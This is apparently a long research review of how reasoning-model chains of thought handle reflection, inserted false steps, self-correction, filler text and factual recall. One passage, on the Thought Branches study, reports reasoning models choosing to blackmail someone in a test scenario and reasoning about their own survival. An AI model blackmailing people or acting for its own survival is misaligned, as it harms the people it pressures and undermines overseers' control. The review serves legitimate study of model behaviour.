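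Testing for a causal effect requires changing the amount of reflection while keeping the questions the same. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, came close to this with three open 32-billion-parameter models. Each time a model proposed an answer in its chain, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the average difference between the model's activations at high and low ratings as a "confidence direction" that they could add to or subtract from the activations.

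Raising confidence in this way made the model 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to produce a backtracking word, such as "Wait", as its next word. Lowering confidence made it 36 to 42 points more likely to do so. This supports the view that uncertainty drives reflection, but the relation is weak in ordinary chains. Within a chain, the rank correlation between the model's stated confidence and its decision to stop at an answer was only 0.22.

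When the researchers kept steering from the middle of a chain onwards, the number of further answer proposals fell by about four or rose by almost five, depending on the direction of steering, but accuracy hardly changed. If extra reflection by itself made models less accurate, almost five more rounds should have lowered accuracy noticeably. However, these were mostly problems in mathematics and science, where a model can work an answer out again.

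*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains by small models for points where the model abandoned one strategy for another. Such shifts occurred in about 6.31% of chains, and those chains were usually less accurate. Yet when the researchers told a model to reconsider problems where its word choices had been most uncertain, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose by 8.41 percentage points. The lower accuracy of chains with spontaneous shifts therefore doesn't show that reconsidering causes errors. The researchers conclude that these shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning.

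### Correcting the first false claim

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment on 40 chains with false answers. They used OpenAI's o3 to find the first false sentence in each chain and write a correction in the chain's style, with phrases such as "Hmm". They inserted the correction before, at or after the false sentence, cut off the rest of the original chain, and had a model continue from the correction. Two experts reviewed each result, and a third settled disagreements.

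In the new chains, the model accepted 71.83% of the edits but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Early corrections had more influence than late ones. The model also accepted corrections more readily in Type II than in Type I, and fewer of the new Type II answers contained errors. Sometimes it rejected the correction and then made new errors. Lu and colleagues call this "chain disloyalty" and say it occurs partly because the inserted claim did not come from the model's own knowledge.

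A more ordinary explanation may be that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original chains, but a much smaller model with 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate it, wrote the continuations and may have known less about RFCs. Correcting a claim also does not supply the answer. A model that accepts in mid-chain that RFC 3866 is about LDAP still has to recall which document that RFC replaced, and the Type I questions are by construction ones that DeepSeek-R1 nearly always got wrong.

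The test also lacks a baseline in which the chains are cut at the same points and the smaller model continues without any correction. *Reflective Confidence* (2025), which describes a method for rescuing chains in which the model's confidence drops, shows why this matters. Restarting the interrupted chains from the last sentence, with no hint about what was wrong, led to a correct answer in 35.4% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with 22.5% because the problems were different, but it suggests that regeneration alone can change an outcome.

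Models do sometimes accept a correction in words without acting on it, which Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, call fake correction. They inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains to tell the model that it had made an error early on. While the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, and in 32.4% it changed the text but kept reasoning from the same mistake. Once it had moved on to later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and outright refusals to 31.1%, leaving less than 5% for true corrections. An error seems much harder to remove after the model has built a complete answer on it.

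### How often reflection changes an answer

The RFC study looked for chains that failed. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reflection does in general, using 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of its marks correct. The study counted all the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

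More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Corrective reflections, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. In the three models Cheng and colleagues studied, 84% to 89% of chains similarly contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times.

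Confirmatory reflection can be harmless. If the first answer is right, as it usually was on the easier problems, confirming it is the best thing reflection can do. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which further raises the share of harmless confirmations. Reflection's effect on the accumulation of errors depends on how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

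In *REIN* (2026), which presents a method that combines reflection with abstention, reflection repaired only 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The net gain was 60 correct answers out of 3,201, or just under 2 percentage points, which is within the range that Kang and colleagues report.

Jiang and colleagues reach a darker conclusion, that later solutions in a chain are more likely to spoil a correct first solution than to rescue a wrong one. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they report these shares:

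| First solution | Later solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 14.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 82.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 3.1% |

These percentages leave out every case in which the first and later solutions were both right. If that was true of 800 chains out of 1,000, the table would cover only the other 200, of which about 28 went from right to wrong, 166 stayed wrong and 6 went from wrong to right. Later solutions would then have spoiled 28 of 828 correct first solutions, or 3.4% rather than 14.1%. They would still have spoiled more solutions than they fixed, unlike in the other two studies. One possible reason for the difference is that Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions themselves, whereas Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the final answer, and a model can write a bad second solution and still return to its first.

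Training on examples of self-correction did little to help models correct their answers in mathematics. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of chains that contained a wrong answer and a later correction from none to all. Whatever the mix, the chance that a trained model would follow a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed at around 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for Qwen2.5 7B. This counts against the hope, raised in the 2023 snowballing study, that models could learn to retract their errors by training on examples of errors followed by apologies.

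Chains with more reflection made better training material. Models trained on chains with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on chains cut off at the first answer, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

### Reflection on questions of fact

All of this evidence about repair rates comes from tasks where a model can try another method, unlike closed-book recall, which is closer to the RFC questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares chains by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at different levels of reasoning effort. In one example, the model began by expressing uncertainty, then recalled or made up details that fitted its initial belief and grew more confident. With more reasoning, false final answers also tended to appear earlier in the chain and recur more often, frequently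 with invented details.

This evidence supports Lu and colleagues more strongly than their own counts do, because varying one model's effort is a better design than comparing easy questions with hard ones. But it still relies on reading the chains to judge confidence. A longer chain also gives any answer, true or false, more chances to recur.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports a benefit of reflection. The confidence that reasoning models state becomes more accurate as the chain progresses, while non-reasoning models show no such trend. When the researchers removed parts of the chains, they found that backtracking and exploring alternatives, which Lu and colleagues associate with false answers, were among the main contributors to the improvement.

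Both results can be true. Confidence may become more accurate on average while still rising without good reason in a minority of chains, and a study that keeps only questions with consistently wrong answers will find that minority. The average result does rule out the broader idea that reflection generally inflates confidence in whatever the model wrote first.

In a related test, *DERELAB* (2026) measures whether models stick to an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it. This bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Qwen3-32B showed less of it with its thinking mode on, but this result covers only one model, and the evidence was in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall it.

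### What reflection needs in order to work

The content of a reflection seems to matter more than its presence. The models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often add a round of checking after giving an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that this checking mostly repeats the earlier reasoning. The researchers took 62 cases in which the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the chains after that answer, and prompted the models to reflect instead on what caused the failure, what would follow if a step were different, and how the strategy should change. This improved correction.

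*Reflective Confidence* makes a similar comparison, with a plain restart as the control. The restart rescued 35.4% of low-confidence chains, while a prompt to reflect on the flaw rescued 65.8%. Small models can also find errors when asked. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given arithmetic and equation problems with one planted error, fairly often identified the exact step containing it.

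A model can find a bad step in arithmetic by doing the calculation again, but it can check Ida Voss's birth year only by comparing 1881 with other things it remembers, such as the year she graduated. If it remembers nothing relevant, anything it adds in support will be another guess. This would explain why the clearest examples of reflection strengthening a false claim involve document titles and protocol details, while the clearest successes involve mathematics.

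If the model never learned a fact, the best result of reflection is therefore abstention. In *REIN*, 262 final outputs gave no substantive answer, and most of these came from incorrect or unreliable drafts. DeepSeek-R1 could have abstained on RFC 3866 when its statements about the document turned into questions.

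## What models do when a false step is inserted into their reasoning

In the RFC audit, DeepSeek-R1's failed chains contained far more false claims than its successful ones, but the questions were also harder. An insertion experiment controls for difficulty by keeping the question the same. Researchers take a chain that a model has written, cut it at a chosen point, add a false step and have the model continue. For comparison, they add a harmless step at the same point. If the model gives more wrong answers after the false step, that step must be the cause, since nothing else differs.

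Inserting a false step into a model's reasoning tests the last three of the four links together: whether later steps rely on the false claim, whether the model fails to correct it, and whether the claim changes the answer. It can't show how often models make false claims on their own, because the researchers supply them. Lu and colleagues instead added corrections to chains that were already wrong.

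### One false step in a correct chain

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 maths olympiad problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved without interference. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

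| Type | Change to the chain |
|---|---|
| Benign | Another model adds a correct next step |
| Benign | Another model rewrites the whole chain so far in different words |
| Neutral | Random characters make the last step unreadable |
| Neutral | A paragraph from Wikipedia replaces the last step |
| Adversarial | Another model adds a wrong next step |
| Adversarial | Another model adds an invented mathematical fact that looks useful |
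| Adversarial | The opening of a chain on an unrelated topic replaces the last step |

The original model then continued each altered chain eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations. The main measure, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The number is 64, since 9 × 64 − 12 = 564.) The false claim inserted into the reasoning was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters continued with "Wait, no", restated the condition in the problem and reasoned correctly from there.

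Most models scored close to 100% after almost every change, and they recovered about as well from false steps as from harmless ones. Early insertions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued chains started by the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered on 65.3% when it continued its own.

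In a harder test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | Accuracy after five |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

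The damage adds up in most models, but more slowly than it would if each wrong step had the same independent chance of ruining the answer. In that case, the 7-billion-parameter model would have fallen to about 74% (0.942⁵). Differences between problems could explain this, since a model may recover from any number of wrong steps on an easy problem but fail at the first on a hard one.

Several features of the design make recovery more likely. Even the smallest model could solve every problem. At the later cut points, many chains probably already contained the correct answer, since Kang and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they reach a first candidate answer.

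Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been right. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write plausible but false steps. In the paper's example for the problem above, the step is that the new number is 500 plus the original number and 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem. The paper describes a check on the rewritten chains but none on whether the inserted steps were false.

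### Doubt and the cost of recovery

Recovery often began with the model expressing doubt. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after an insertion, especially a neutral or adversarial one, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Rewriting the chain had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hesitant phrases, and only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next expressed doubt. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting an invented fact. This suggests that doubt helps models recover. However, lost content may explain part of the drop, since GPT-5.1 judged that 7 of 100 rewritten maths chains were not equivalent to the originals.

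A more direct test was to add "Wait" after the insertion. On the logic problems, this raised majority robustness by 7 to 21 percentage points after an unrelated opening, depending on the cut point. After an invented fact, it raised it by only about 0.5 to 1 point, but most models had little room to improve.

Recovery made the models' chains longer. For the median model, an invented fact made the chain 20% longer than the original, compared with 6% for a correct step from another model and 158% for a Wikipedia paragraph. The paper's averages for invented facts are higher, between 45% and 83% depending on the cut point, because they include Phi-4-reasoning-plus. That model's chains grew by 392% after an invented fact but also by 404% after a correct step, so the false content can't explain the growth.

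### A whole wrong line of thought

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results when longer passages were placed at the very start of a chain. The study tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on maths, science and coding questions. The passages were empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. All four types lowered accuracy, and in the most extreme case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

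The models could often recognize the same passages as unhelpful. When the researchers asked directly whether a passage addressed the question, the larger models identified nearly all the unrelated ones. But when such a passage appeared in their own reasoning chain, they tended to continue from it.

The researchers read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short unrelated passage was inserted into its reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 cases, but only to check details within the wrong topic. Step 6 of the bridge example has the same flaw.

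Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Accuracy still reached only about half its normal level at best.

Four of the distilled models, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement. The insertions and the problems are more likely reasons:

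| | von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Usually one step | Up to a complete chain with a final answer |
| Text before it | At least a tenth of a correct chain | None |
| Problems | Only those that every model had solved | For wrong solutions, only those that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed at least once in five attempts |

If only one step is false, the correct steps around it may contradict it. After a complete wrong solution, the model can detect the error only by checking against the question. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B rarely corrected an early error once it had completed a first solution.

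von Recum and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues' method is closer to an attack on the prompt than to a natural error, because it does not use the model's own chain. This is a fair criticism of the unrelated passages. The wrong solutions are more realistic, since a smaller model from the same family wrote them in answer to the same question.

The effect of model size also depended on what was inserted. Larger models generally recovered better from a single inserted step, but after the first tenth of an unrelated chain, the smallest model in Yang and colleagues' main test scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The larger models tended more strongly to continue in line with the inserted passage. Because that passage was off topic, the result is weak evidence about how larger models handle a false claim that is relevant to the question.

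A false birth year falls between the two designs. It is only one step, but the chain may contain nothing that contradicts it.

### Earlier mistakes in the same conversation

A false step could also make further mistakes more likely, even ones that do not follow from it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each common word in a set a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. Even so, Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning chain, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

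The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each new reply only on whether the model had updated the total correctly, so errors carried over from the history did not count against it. If the history wrongly gave the total as 60 and the next word was worth 7, a reply of 67 counted as correct.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

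With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns before each new one, so the models saw only their earlier answers, and the researchers found that the new chains did not refer back to them. The result therefore shows that a new chain can protect a model from old wrong answers, but not that a model can ignore mistakes made earlier in the same chain, which is what the proposed mechanism concerns.

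Two other results suggest that writing out steps isn't enough to prevent errors. Models prompted to reason step by step still made more errors when their history contained more errors. Telling the Qwen3 thinking models to recheck the total barely helped, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the recheck. Giving non-reasoning models only the most recent turns did help, because it removed many of the old errors from their context.

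### Inserted errors and the model's own errors

A model may more easily reject a false step that it did not write. This raises the question of whether a model is less likely to reject an error because it appears in its own reply, and the separate question of whether the errors a model makes naturally are harder for it to detect.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the first by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply. A simple example is the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. The study defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

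blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Models can have a blind spot for their own errors, correcting them less often than the same errors in a user's message. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, this blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to do so unprompted. In reasoning models the blind spot was small or negative. On grade-school maths, for example, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

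Reasoning models therefore don't seem to be less critical of a claim just because it appears in their own output. But the researcher had chosen those errors. Tsui also took mathematical and factual errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These errors are harder to catch than average because the models had already missed them once, but the errors that models miss are the ones that reach final answers.

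Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared inserting sentences from outside a model's reasoning chain with inserting sentences the model might have written itself at that point. They gave reasoning models an opportunity to blackmail someone, then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other chains. To get the rest, the researchers had the model continue its own chain many times from the same point and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

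Sentences the model had not written itself had almost no effect on how often it chose blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. The experiment tested decisions rather than factual questions, but the result implies that insertion experiments can underestimate how strongly a model's own false step would influence it.

The experiment on single steps shows signs of the same problem. When the distilled 14-billion-parameter model was given a correct step from another model, it also began with "Wait" before concluding that the step was right. Part of its doubt was evidently a reaction to unfamiliar text. The year 1881 would not be unfamiliar to a model that had just generated it as a likely year for Ida Voss's birth.

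### Facts that no calculation can check

A model that can recover from a false step in mathematics may not recover from a false recalled fact, because it cannot recalculate the fact. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback. A model answering a closed-book question about a birth year has no such feedback.

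Models can follow a false step even when the correct fact is in the prompt. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about invented words and asked questions that required two to six lookups in sequence. The models had to write down the result of each lookup, and the researchers replaced one of these results with a wrong word before letting the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, Qwen3-4B gave exactly the answer that followed from the wrong word, although the correct entry was still in the prompt.

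This is almost the opposite of the near-total recovery in mathematics. The difference in subject may not be the only cause, because Qwen3-4B is small and the required format, a numbered list of results followed by an answer, left little room for reflection. Still, near-perfect recovery on olympiad problems is a poor guide to how a model will handle a false item in a series of lookups.

### Whether the written steps cause the answer

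The mechanism works only if the answer depends on what the chain states. But a model that has learned the wrong birth year might give Voss's age as 31 with or without a chain. The sentence "Voss was born in 1881" would then reflect the model's error without causing the answer.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) formally describes the two possibilities. Either the computation behind a step affects the answer through the reasoning that follows, or the earlier text has already largely determined the answer and the step only puts something into words. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart by replacing the step, having the model regenerate all later steps, and checking whether it still reaches the correct answer. If it does not, the step was necessary.

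If replacing the text of a step changes the answer, this doesn't prove that the model was using the original step, because it may be responding to the visible tampering. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore repeated their test without changing the text. They ran the model on a second prompt in which one fact was different, so that one step named a different word. They then copied the model's activations, the internal numbers in which it represents the text, from that word into the original run. If the answer changed to the one that followed from the different word, the model had been using the step.

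This happened in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same activations to a random position. Changing the activations for the fact in the prompt, which gives a rough upper limit, worked in 83% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps, and its rate fell from 68.4% on questions with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six.

Replacing the text gave higher figures than copying activations for both models, so the researchers conclude that text edits overstate how much an answer depends on the steps. The gap may also reflect flaws in their method, which copied only part of the activations when the two words differed in length. The experiment covers only two small models and one artificial task.

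Macar and colleagues tested the causal role of whole chains. They gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint had worked, they took one chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of each chain and had it continue 100 times.

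The more of the chain the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, so the hint still affected the answer through the written text after the hint itself was removed. In most chains the effect grew gradually and did not come from any single sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains it wrote with a hint.

Other steps make little difference. In the blackmail scenarios, the models often wrote about their own survival, but removing these statements had almost no effect on their decisions. The researchers had to keep regenerating the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain, because a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. A model that favours 1881 could bring the year back in the same way.

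These experiments support the link between false steps and wrong answers, but also show that its strength varies. In Qwen3-4B, about three steps in four affected the answer, so a false step would usually do harm unless the model corrected it. In Qwen3-1.7B, on the longest questions, about seven steps in ten did not affect the answer. A false step there would often be harmless, but correcting it would often not fix a wrong answer.

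The chains with hidden hints also show that many slightly biased choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, can together lead to a wrong answer without one decisive false claim. Correcting a single sentence in such a chain may achieve little, which could be another reason why Lu and colleagues' corrections reversed so few false outcomes. Meaningless filler text improves models' recall of some facts, so a chain can be useful even when it states nothing.

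## How thinking helps models recall facts, and what false intermediate facts do to the answer

Several studies from 2026 found that models recall more facts when they write a reasoning chain first, which many of these papers call "thinking". This happens even with simple questions, such as one about a birth year, where there is nothing to work out. We would expect the opposite if a chain mainly gave the model more chances to make false claims. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reasons and also tested whether false facts in a chain go together with false answers.

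### The same model with and without a chain

The researchers used three hybrid models, in which the user can switch the reasoning chain on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both settings, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in stored knowledge. None of the models could search the web.

The two tests were SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and EntityQuestions, which puts names into fixed question templates. From EntityQuestions, the researchers drew 250 questions on each of four relations: a product's maker, a musician's record label, a work's author and a person's spouse. They chose these relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess.

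For each question they sampled 100 answers in each setting and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 right answers in 100, pass@1 is 2% but pass@50 is 75%. A high k therefore shows whether the model can produce the answer at all, while a user who asks once gets pass@1.

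Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. By contrast, in studies of mathematics and programming that compared a base model with a version trained to reason, the gains usually appeared at small k and vanished at large k. This suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach.

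To sum up each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over every k from 1 to 100, with k itself as the weight:

Ω = Σ k · (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ k

More than half of Ω's weight is on values of k above 70, and pass@1 gets 1/5,050 of it. Ω therefore measures what a model can get right in many attempts, and is almost unaffected by how often its first answer is right. By this measure, the weaker models gained more from reasoning than the stronger ones.

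A chain might help by breaking a complicated question into parts, as in the bridge example, where the model needed two dates and a subtraction, but it can also help when there is nothing to break down. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions require only one step, and chains improved results on these too. The researchers compared the simple questions with those that the test's makers had labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, and found no evidence that chains helped more on the complex ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it wasn't clear that they helped on the complex questions at all. The complex group is small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

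Pass@k can rise without better recall, because a model whose guesses vary more will hit the right answer more often in 100 attempts. The choice of relations limits this problem on EntityQuestions, but some SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a year, and a hundred varied guesses will often include the right one. However, pass@1 also rose, which more varied guessing would not reliably cause.

### Extra computation

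A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Every token it writes before the answer adds another pass, and later tokens can use the results. A reasoning chain could therefore help even if its words meant nothing.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it matched the length of the original chain, and had the model answer from there. The table gives pass@1:

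| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own chain | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a later analysis that left out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate. If the figures are taken at face value, the filler accounted for at least three-quarters of the gain in first-answer accuracy.

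Some of that gain may come from switching reasoning on rather than from the extra computation, for instance because the model's training contained more examples in that mode. The researchers therefore also ran the model in reasoning mode with a single "Let me think." The repeated version did consistently better, and only this difference isolates the effect of length. The rise from 20.6% to 26.2% also includes any effect of the mode itself.

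One of their examples is the question of when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model said 2019. With reasoning, it correctly said 2018, although its chain only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. It also said 2018 after the full-length filler, but got the year wrong after a single "Let me think." The example illustrates the idea well, but the first answer was only one year off, so the model could also have corrected it by a lucky guess.

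On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved Ω, with some fluctuation, up to 2,048 tokens, but Ω then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched the model's own chains. Real chains of different lengths also differ in content, so we can't infer from this result how long a real chain should be.

Early studies of chain-of-thought prompting found no benefit from filler, but newer models seem to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains from strings of dots, numbers or letters in open models on four kinds of task. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. The computation account predicts this, because a token can draw only on earlier text, so filler placed before the question can't process it. With filler, a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 43% to 47% on a task about letter positions but did not improve on addition.

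The choice of filler can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers slightly improved a large Qwen3 model's accuracy at four-digit multiplication, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought it close to zero. Some filler evidently changes a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the extra computation it allows. Repeating "Let me think." hundreds of times might do the same, because the sentence has a meaning. Gekhman and colleagues' case would be stronger if they had tried several different fillers in place of the chain.

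### Recalling related facts

The chains that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for these questions seldom contained a derivation. They contained candidate answers, descriptions of searches and facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues propose that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, and call this factual priming. The idea comes from psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

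They tested it in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts every self-contained factual statement from a chain.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash deletes those that only repeat the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro deletes any that answer the question, whether with the correct answer or with the one the model eventually gave.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the question again with the remaining list, which either replaces its chain or appears in the prompt with reasoning off.

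For comparison, the model also answered with meaningless text of about the same length in place of each list. It did considerably better with the lists in both arrangements. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with a list in place of the chain as with the full chain, and the list was far shorter.

The paper's main example asks who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, switched reasoning off and put the rest of the list in the prompt. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

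The filler result rules out extra computation as the explanation in this case. But listing the first nine kings both brings Nepal's monarchy to mind and eliminates nine wrong answers, including the seventh king, which reduces the question to who came next. This is close to working out the answer. A looser association, such as recalling where an architect studied to recall when she was born, might help less.

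The lists could also give the answer away indirectly. A model writes these facts while working toward an answer, so a list that repeatedly mentions one person hints that this person is the answer. To check for this, the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer in any context. The gain shrank, but the lists still clearly outperformed the filler.

Because the researchers added the facts themselves and kept the question fixed, this is causal evidence that what a chain states can change the answer. A false fact in the chain could therefore lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model that correctly recalls that Ida Voss graduated in 1893 might estimate that she was born in 1871, but if it wrongly recalls 1903, it might estimate 1881 instead.

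### Stored facts that models cannot reach directly

Priming can retrieve an answer only if the model has stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models store facts that they fail to produce. Its test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models, with and without thinking.

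They say that a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in its original setting. For example, the model might see the opening of the Wikipedia article on the band Love and Money, which names three of its founders and is cut off just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model passes if more than half of its gradable responses supply his name, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They turn thinking off for this part so that the model cannot reason its way to the answer.

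To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass the same threshold without the passage on each of four questions, two wordings that ask for the bassist and two that ask which band he formed. A fact that the model encodes but does not know counts as a recall failure.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. With thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall directly, and less than 20% of those it had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts. If the models were mainly guessing or combining other knowledge, it should matter less whether they had stored the fact itself.

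Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest:

| Model | Encoded facts | Recalled directly | Added by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | From the most visited fifth of pages | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | From the least visited fifth of pages | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5 | Asked in the order of the source text | 82.9% | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | Asked in reverse | 74% | 19 points |

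Calderon and colleagues also found that, across repeated attempts at a question, thinking made models trained to reason more likely to give at least one right answer and more likely to be right every time. If thinking only made the answers more varied, the models would seldom be right every time. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had no such training, and prompting them to reason step by step raised their chance of at least one right answer but made them less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although these models differ from the others in many other ways.

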